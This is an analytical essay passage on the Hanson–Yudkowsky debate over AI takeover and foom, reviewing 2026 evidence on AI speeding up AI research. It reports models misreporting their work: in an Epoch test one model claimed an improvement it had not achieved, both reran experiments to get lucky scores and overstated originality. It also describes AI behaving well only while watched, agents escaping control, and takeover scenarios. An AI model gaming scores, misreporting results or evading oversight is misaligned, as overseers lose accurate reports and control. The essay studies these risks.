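Hanson still bases his forecast on past jumps in economic growth. In *AI risk, again* he expected the next transition, probably to an economy that AI dominates, to take roughly a decade, whereas in 2008 he had expected it to take a few years at most. He thought a decade was plenty of time for ordinary software testing to turn up problems with an AI's goals. After the transition, the economy might double every few months or faster, and another transition could follow within a year or two.

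Shapira didn't see what justified extrapolating from past economic transitions. If someone asked whether a 100-megaton bomb on New York would kill everyone on Earth, you would work out what the bomb does rather than look up how long such transitions usually take. Only then would you know whether the growth record was relevant. He thought the same applied to AI, and compared its present state to a pile of uranium whose *k* is approaching 1, the point at which a chain reaction sustains itself.

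Hanson replied that Shapira called his rates arbitrary but had "no other basis for estimating such rates" and was only appealing to uncertainty. Shapira expected fast progress because he thought simple designs for very powerful planners probably exist, and he asked why the path to the first one should be long. That argument doesn't supply a rate, but Hanson's own estimate comes from three transitions, which are too few to say with any confidence how long a fourth would take.

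Hanson also wrote that in those transitions large parts of the world grew together, and that no tiny part suddenly exterminated the rest. This fits farming and industry but not the rise of humans, which began with perhaps a few thousand people in East Africa and left little of the other hominids except some shared genes. In 2008 Hanson explained that rise by saying that other species couldn't copy what made humans successful. If he was right, the historical record is reassuring only to the extent that others can copy the leading AI, and people may not be safe even if other AIs can copy it.

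More time for testing also helps only if the tests are informative. MIRI compares testing an AI to giving a candidate power in a board game, while they know you are watching, to see whether they would abuse real power. Even a fairly dim candidate would know to behave. The commenter who had argued with Hanson about revenue added that most ordinary software ships with plenty of bugs, and that the stricter methods of fields like aerospace are hard to apply to trained networks.

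Hanson also pointed out that about every three decades since the 1930s, impressive new machines have set off fears that automation would soon take all the jobs, and that each time the fears were wrong. Shapira didn't count this as evidence, because he thinks the danger begins near human-level ability and none of those machines came close.

### Whether to wait for concrete systems

Hanson argues that even people who take the risk seriously might do better to work on it later. In 2019 he told AI Impacts, in *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, that we will know more about the problem in future and that money spent now has other uses, so anyone who wants a large effort today needs a compelling reason. He later argued that someone in the year 1500 could have done little to work out how to control the organisations and weapons of the 20th century. He would rather save the resources, or spend them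 on controlling the organisations we already have.

He also thinks slowing AI down could sacrifice a great deal of progress. He wrote that worriers assume the world could have the same progress spread over a longer time. His counterexample is nuclear power, where he says fear of disasters led to regulation that has kept the technology from reaching most of its potential for seventy years.

Shapira accepted that control is complicated and that people in 1500 couldn't have planned for it, but argued that they weren't facing something more intelligent than a hundred von Neumanns, which might arrive within a decade or two and would probably wipe them out if they failed to control it. MIRI thinks humanity probably wouldn't survive a "wait and see" approach, because nobody can tell in advance where the point of no return lies. It thinks solving alignment could take several generations of researchers,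 so it wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence, starting with an "off switch" for frontier AI development.

The two sides disagree about whether the world can recover from its first serious failure. Hanson's advice is sensible if recovery is possible, but would be disastrous otherwise. His argument is also a weaker reason to put off safety work than it was in 2019. He wanted people to learn control from "concrete fielded systems", and companies have now deployed many thousands of agents, some of which have got out of control. By his own reasoning, work on controlling them should be much more productive today.

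### Firms, law and competition

Hanson points out that people already live alongside powerful agents whose interests differ from theirs. He wrote that a large organisation is in effect a superintelligence compared with any one person. Organisations are hard to control, but competition between them keeps the results tolerable. He expects the same of AI-run ventures. Some would suffer "the equivalent of a coup", but if each were only a small part of the world, humans as a whole would do fine.

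The principal-agent problem is economists' term for the difficulty of getting someone to act in your interest when their interests differ from yours. In *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion* (2023), a podcast with the writer Richard Hanania, Hanson explained why he isn't very worried about this problem with AI. He has argued since 2009 that it is more important for powerful machines to obey the law than to share our values. He also thinks economics still applies when the agents are very smart, because most economic theory already describes abstract agents who always make the best possible move.

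This reply is better than it may look, since his critics often treat superintelligence as a reason to discard economics. But economics doesn't imply that trade is the best option. A stronger party can gain from trading with a weaker one, but if it can gain more by getting rid of the weaker one, it may do that. MIRI's example is that once people had cars, they stopped trading with horses and slaughtered the surplus for glue. Shapira added that we can learn very little from controlling a group of humans about how to control something much smarter than any human. Firms also have trouble coordinating because their employees have their own aims, while training can adjust every part of a network towards one objective.

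Competition between AIs might stop any one of them from robbing the others, but it would protect people only if the AIs had some reason to uphold human property rights along with their own. Hanson expects them to have such a reason, and his critics don't.

His critics also deny that companies can choose what their AIs value. Hanson wrote that firms and their customers would roughly choose the values implicit in what AIs do. One reader of the April essay called this the crux and thought present technology was completely incapable of giving them that choice. Another replied that GPT-4 was clearly much better aligned after training on human feedback than the raw model, and was unlikely to be pretending. MIRI holds that an AI can give the right answers on an ethics test without having human values.

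Hanson's preferred policy relies on law in the same way. In *Robots took most jobs insurance* he proposed a way for workers to protect themselves if machines suddenly took nearly all the jobs. One could define the event, *E*, as a fall in the share of people in the labour force from above 35% to below 10% in under ten years, before some date. A fund would buy global stocks, bonds and property, *A*, and split each unit into two claims. One pays out if *E* happens and the other if it doesn't, so their prices must add up to the price of the whole:

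*p*(*A*) = *p*(*A* if *E*) + *p*(*A* if not *E*)

Workers would buy the first claim and investors the second. If the whole unit cost $100 and the workers' claim cost $3, the price would imply a chance of very roughly 3% for *E*. Hanson estimates that insuring a $30,000 job against a risk of 1% a year would cost about $300 a year. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objected that insured workers would still suffer if mass unemployment transformed society for the worse. Hanson answered that the more people had insurance, the less society would worsen.

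Hanson linked to the plan again on X in January 2026, so he evidently still thinks it worth pursuing. He called it the most obviously helpful response to advanced AI, and was frustrated that no one he knew who worried about AI had taken it up. They have a reason not to, since the plan protects people who lose their wages while courts and stock markets keep working, and it pays nothing to anyone in the future Yudkowsky describes.

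### AIs as descendants

Hanson thinks much of the fear of AI is really a fear of the future. In *Why not wait on AI risk?* he compared it to older worries about letting in too many foreigners, or giving the young too much freedom to change inherited traditions. In *What are reasonable AI fears?* he attributed people's willingness to "other" AIs to prejudice against metal minds and a fear of change worsened by ignorance. He regards AIs as our "mind children", and argues that our biological descendants would also come to have values we'd find strange, yet few people think this gives us the right to stop them. He wrote that anyone who wants to prevent such change should consider a central power strong enough to control change worldwide, and that AI wouldn't be the main reason for creating one.

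The philosopher Joe Carlsmith was sympathetic to Hanson's critique, though he found parts of it unconvincing. In *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* (2024), he agreed that it points to something uncomfortable. He thought people were right to be wary of anyone who wants extreme control over the future, and noted that both the humans and the AIs in Yudkowsky's story want such control.

The comparison with children works well against some fears. If AIs outcompete people peacefully and their culture slowly drifts away from ours, it is hard to say why that is worse than what our great-grandchildren might do anyway. The comparison doesn't answer the fear that AIs will kill people for raw materials, because children don't usually kill their parents. Hanson has to answer that fear with his other arguments, that no single AI will get far enough ahead to do this and that the law will still restrain AIs.

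### What the probabilities refer to

In the document Yudkowsky helped write, MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments respond aggressively and soon. Soares hasn't paid into his retirement account for a decade, and he thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left, according to Gioino (2026) in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*. When Hanson and Shapira debated in July 2024, Shapira's P(doom), the probability of a catastrophe on the scale of extinction, was about 50% and Hanson's was under 1%.

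Part of this gap comes from how the two men define doom. If AIs gradually take over the world's work and wealth, and biological humans dwindle over the generations and disappear, Hanson can accept this as parents handing over to their children. Yudkowsky would call it doom unless the AIs cared about something worthwhile, which he doesn't expect of any AI built with present methods. So they could predict the same future and still give very different probabilities of doom.

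Hanson also considered the case in which an AI kills everyone because their atoms are worth more to it than anything they can do. He granted that this would be "a suboptimal outcome" from humans' point of view, but he thinks it almost certainly won't happen, while Yudkowsky expects something very like it.

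## Whether AI now speeds up its own development, and whether one lab pulls ahead

In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about foom, a sudden jump that takes one AI system far beyond everything else in the world. Researchers can now measure three things at issue in that argument: whether AI speeds up AI research, whether the gains stay with one project, and whether the wider economy speeds up too.

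On Yudkowsky's view, AI should increasingly speed up AI research, and at some point one project should pull far ahead of the others. This could happen before AI has changed the economy much, because a system that improves itself doesn't need customers. Hanson can accept that AI helps AI researchers, since better tools have always helped toolmakers. But he would expect rivals to stay close, and economic growth to speed up along with AI progress. His forecasts of economic growth rates apply after the transition to machine intelligence, so slower growth today doesn't refute them.

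### How much faster AI research has become

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its staff. They estimated that on well-specified tasks, meaning those a program or a language model can grade, Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

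The main public measurement is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index in which Epoch AI combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gives 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

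In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI alone has raised it to about 1.7 times, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7.

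Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. The redacted material includes METR's reasons for attributing most of the speed-up in progress to AI. Outsiders can therefore examine some of the evidence for the speed-up, but they have to trust METR about its cause, which matters more to the dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky. One reason to trust METR is that its team had not expected a substantial speed-up, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

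Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-driven acceleration. The company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) thought METR's figures showed that Anthropic had already crossed it. On 10 November Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. Anthropic had earlier been slower than METR to see the change. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) said it was plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

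METR also measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes in half its attempts. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks, doubling about every 3.6 months.

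The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person's time and another's would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be as short as about 12 hours or as long as about 62.

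### What the models still do badly

Models do much worse when a task calls for judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing a research direction also calls for judgment, because nobody can check the answer quickly.

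Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a training method that beat a strong baseline (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. The researchers compared the results with a recent human invention, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on that method.

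Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but its method slowed training. Epoch AI put the figure at 15% after adjusting for time and excluding gains from outside the task's rules. Fable 5's method brought no improvement, although the model reported one. Both models repeated nearly identical runs to get a better score by chance, and their write-ups overstated how original their methods were. Two newer models, whose training data probably included the human method, did better but didn't fully match it. This suggests that models have trouble carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them.

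One invention is a small sample, and Anthropic's researchers were using stronger internal models by the time the results came out. The test is still evidence against the idea that AI can already run a research programme alone. It is consistent with METR's estimate, since AI can double a lab's pace by writing code and running experiments while people decide what to try.

Work inside companies also looks harder for AI than benchmark tasks. The futurist Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's chart with data OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. He also found that OpenAI's horizon on real work grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. This is the best evidence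 against treating the 27-hour figure as a general measure of what AI can do unsupervised.

### The gap between labs

So far no lab has pulled far ahead. In late October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 were tied close behind. In November the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 first, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the same month.

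Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are not far behind either. Mantell and Stewart found that the best of them scored about as well on cybersecurity as the top closed models had six or seven months earlier.

These rankings leave out the labs' internal models. Mowshowitz argued that public models alone might suggest a single jump in ability followed by progress at the old rate, but that adding Anthropic's internal models reveals the acceleration. Outsiders have no comparable figures for OpenAI and Google, so they can't tell whether the gap between the labs' internal models is larger than the gap in the public rankings.

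Anthropic's plan has something in common with that of UberTool, Hanson's imaginary firm that uses its tools to build better tools. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the company's stock-market prospectus that its core business plan was "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement. Anthropic expected to lose to its rivals if the plan failed. Hanson had asked what could convince an investor that such a plan had even a tiny chance of working. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time it filed the prospectus.

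But UberTool was supposed to keep its tools secret until it could dominate most industries, whereas Anthropic sells its models to the public and depends heavily on other firms. According to Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), it has computing agreements worth about $114.5 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft. Google is also one of its main competitors. Hanson had listed the need to buy inputs from rivals among the factors that affect how far a leader can get ahead. Anthropic's reliance on Google for computing gives Google a share of Anthropic's success and some power over it.

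Hanson expected all this, but it doesn't rule out a later foom. In Yudkowsky's scenario, competitors can also look similar until one of them crosses a threshold, as in his comparison with a nuclear reactor.

A fixed lag in time also becomes a larger gap in ability as progress speeds up. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a rival six months behind the leader has a horizon about a third as long, since 2^(6/3.6) is about 3.2. If they doubled every month, the leader's horizon would be 64 times as long as the rival's. For Hanson to be right, the lag would have to shrink about as fast as progress accelerates. Rivals might shorten it by using AI to speed up their own research or by training on the leader's outputs, but training on those outputs would be much harder if the leader stopped releasing its best models.

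### The wider economy

In *Foom Update* (2022), Hanson thought AI was still far from displacing humans in many tasks. That was true then but is much less true now. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for, and measures how often evaluators judge the result at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

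That still leaves most of the projects unfinished, and a model that can finish a project can't necessarily replace the person who would have done it. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models 11 tasks from their own workplace, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles. The best two models met 65% of the requirements on average, and the researchers concluded that AI could not yet take over the work.

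AI companies' revenue has grown much faster than anything in Hanson's history of growth. Anthropic's rose from $41 million in 2023 to $4.6 billion in 2025, and was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 alone, according to Huxiu. Benjamin Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. By his later count, OpenAI and Anthropic together were taking in revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year by July.

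AI's effect on total output is still small. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the accompanying stock-market boom. Much of the money went on imports. He called the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large". The gain so far has therefore come mostly from spending on AI, with very little from higher productivity.

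The evidence so far doesn't fit either man's forecast well. Hanson expected machine intelligence to speed up the whole economy, but AI research has sped up first. Yudkowsky had in mind an isolated project, but AI companies depend on the wider economy for hundreds of billions of dollars in chips, power and sales. Productivity often takes years to respond to a new technology, so the economy could still speed up along with AI, which would look much more like Hanson's forecast.

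### Whether faster research leads to foom

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defines recursive self-improvement as "AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI". By that definition, it has already begun. In 2008, Yudkowsky used the term more narrowly, for a system that installs each improvement in itself and immediately thinks better.

People at AI labs still decide which results to trust and what to build. An improvement usually has to go into another training run before it produces a better model, and the model that helped find it does not improve in the meantime. METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

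Cotra makes a strong case that the first kind of self-improvement leads to the second. Suppose more compute and better algorithms each used to contribute half of the growth in AI's abilities. To double the total growth rate while compute grows at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast, since 0.5 + 1.5 = 2. Researchers also need compute for experiments, and if this compute matters as much as their labour, tripling the pace of discovery takes 3² = 9 times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra put the initial increase in labour at 4 to 9 times. She thought it might now be about 10, because researchers use up the easier discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

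If this is right, AI already helps researchers far more than the twofold figure suggests, and each better model should help them more. METR found no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. People still do parts of the work, and they slow it down as the delayed neutrons slowed Fermi's reaction in Yudkowsky's reactor analogy. Once AI can do those parts too, the work will no longer have to wait for people.

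In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. By this they mean AI so good that a company would choose it alone over the best human research team without AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance that by November AI would speed up progress as much as it now seems to have done. They name METR's report as the biggest single reason for the change, so their forecast adds little independent support to it.

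The best argument on the other side starts from the same arithmetic. If ten times the labour only doubles the pace of progress, most of the extra labour is wasted because faster thinking doesn't remove the other limits. Yudkowsky made this point about Engelbart's team, whose tools sped up only a small part of its work. A commenter on a post by the METR researcher Thomas Kwa argued that if half of a project is work other than coding, and nothing can speed up or replace that half, even instant coding can at most double the output. The remaining work includes experiments, training runs and the kind of judgment at which METR and Epoch AI found models weak.

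Cotra's assumptions also show what would have to be true for the loop to keep accelerating. Suppose that compute for experiments stays fixed. Each time AI's abilities double, the amount of research labour rises by a factor *L* and the next doubling becomes *D* times as hard. The pace of progress then changes by

√*L* / *D*

If labour rises eightfold and difficulty doubles, the pace rises by a factor of about 1.4. If labour only doubles while difficulty doubles, the pace falls to about 0.7 times its earlier level. If the pace keeps rising by a factor of 1.4, each doubling takes about 0.7 times as long as the one before, so even an endless series of doublings would take only 3.4 times as long as the first. Something outside the formula would have to stop the acceleration. If the first doubling took a year, later ones would take weeks and then days, and the foom Yudkowsky described would arrive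 after a few years of what looked like ordinary fast progress.

This formula doesn't predict which lab will reach AI self-improvement first. Several labs could do so within months of one another, which would fit both Yudkowsky's prediction of self-improvement and Hanson's prediction of a global takeoff. The formula also requires values for *L* and *D* that nobody outside the labs can estimate well, because Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks.
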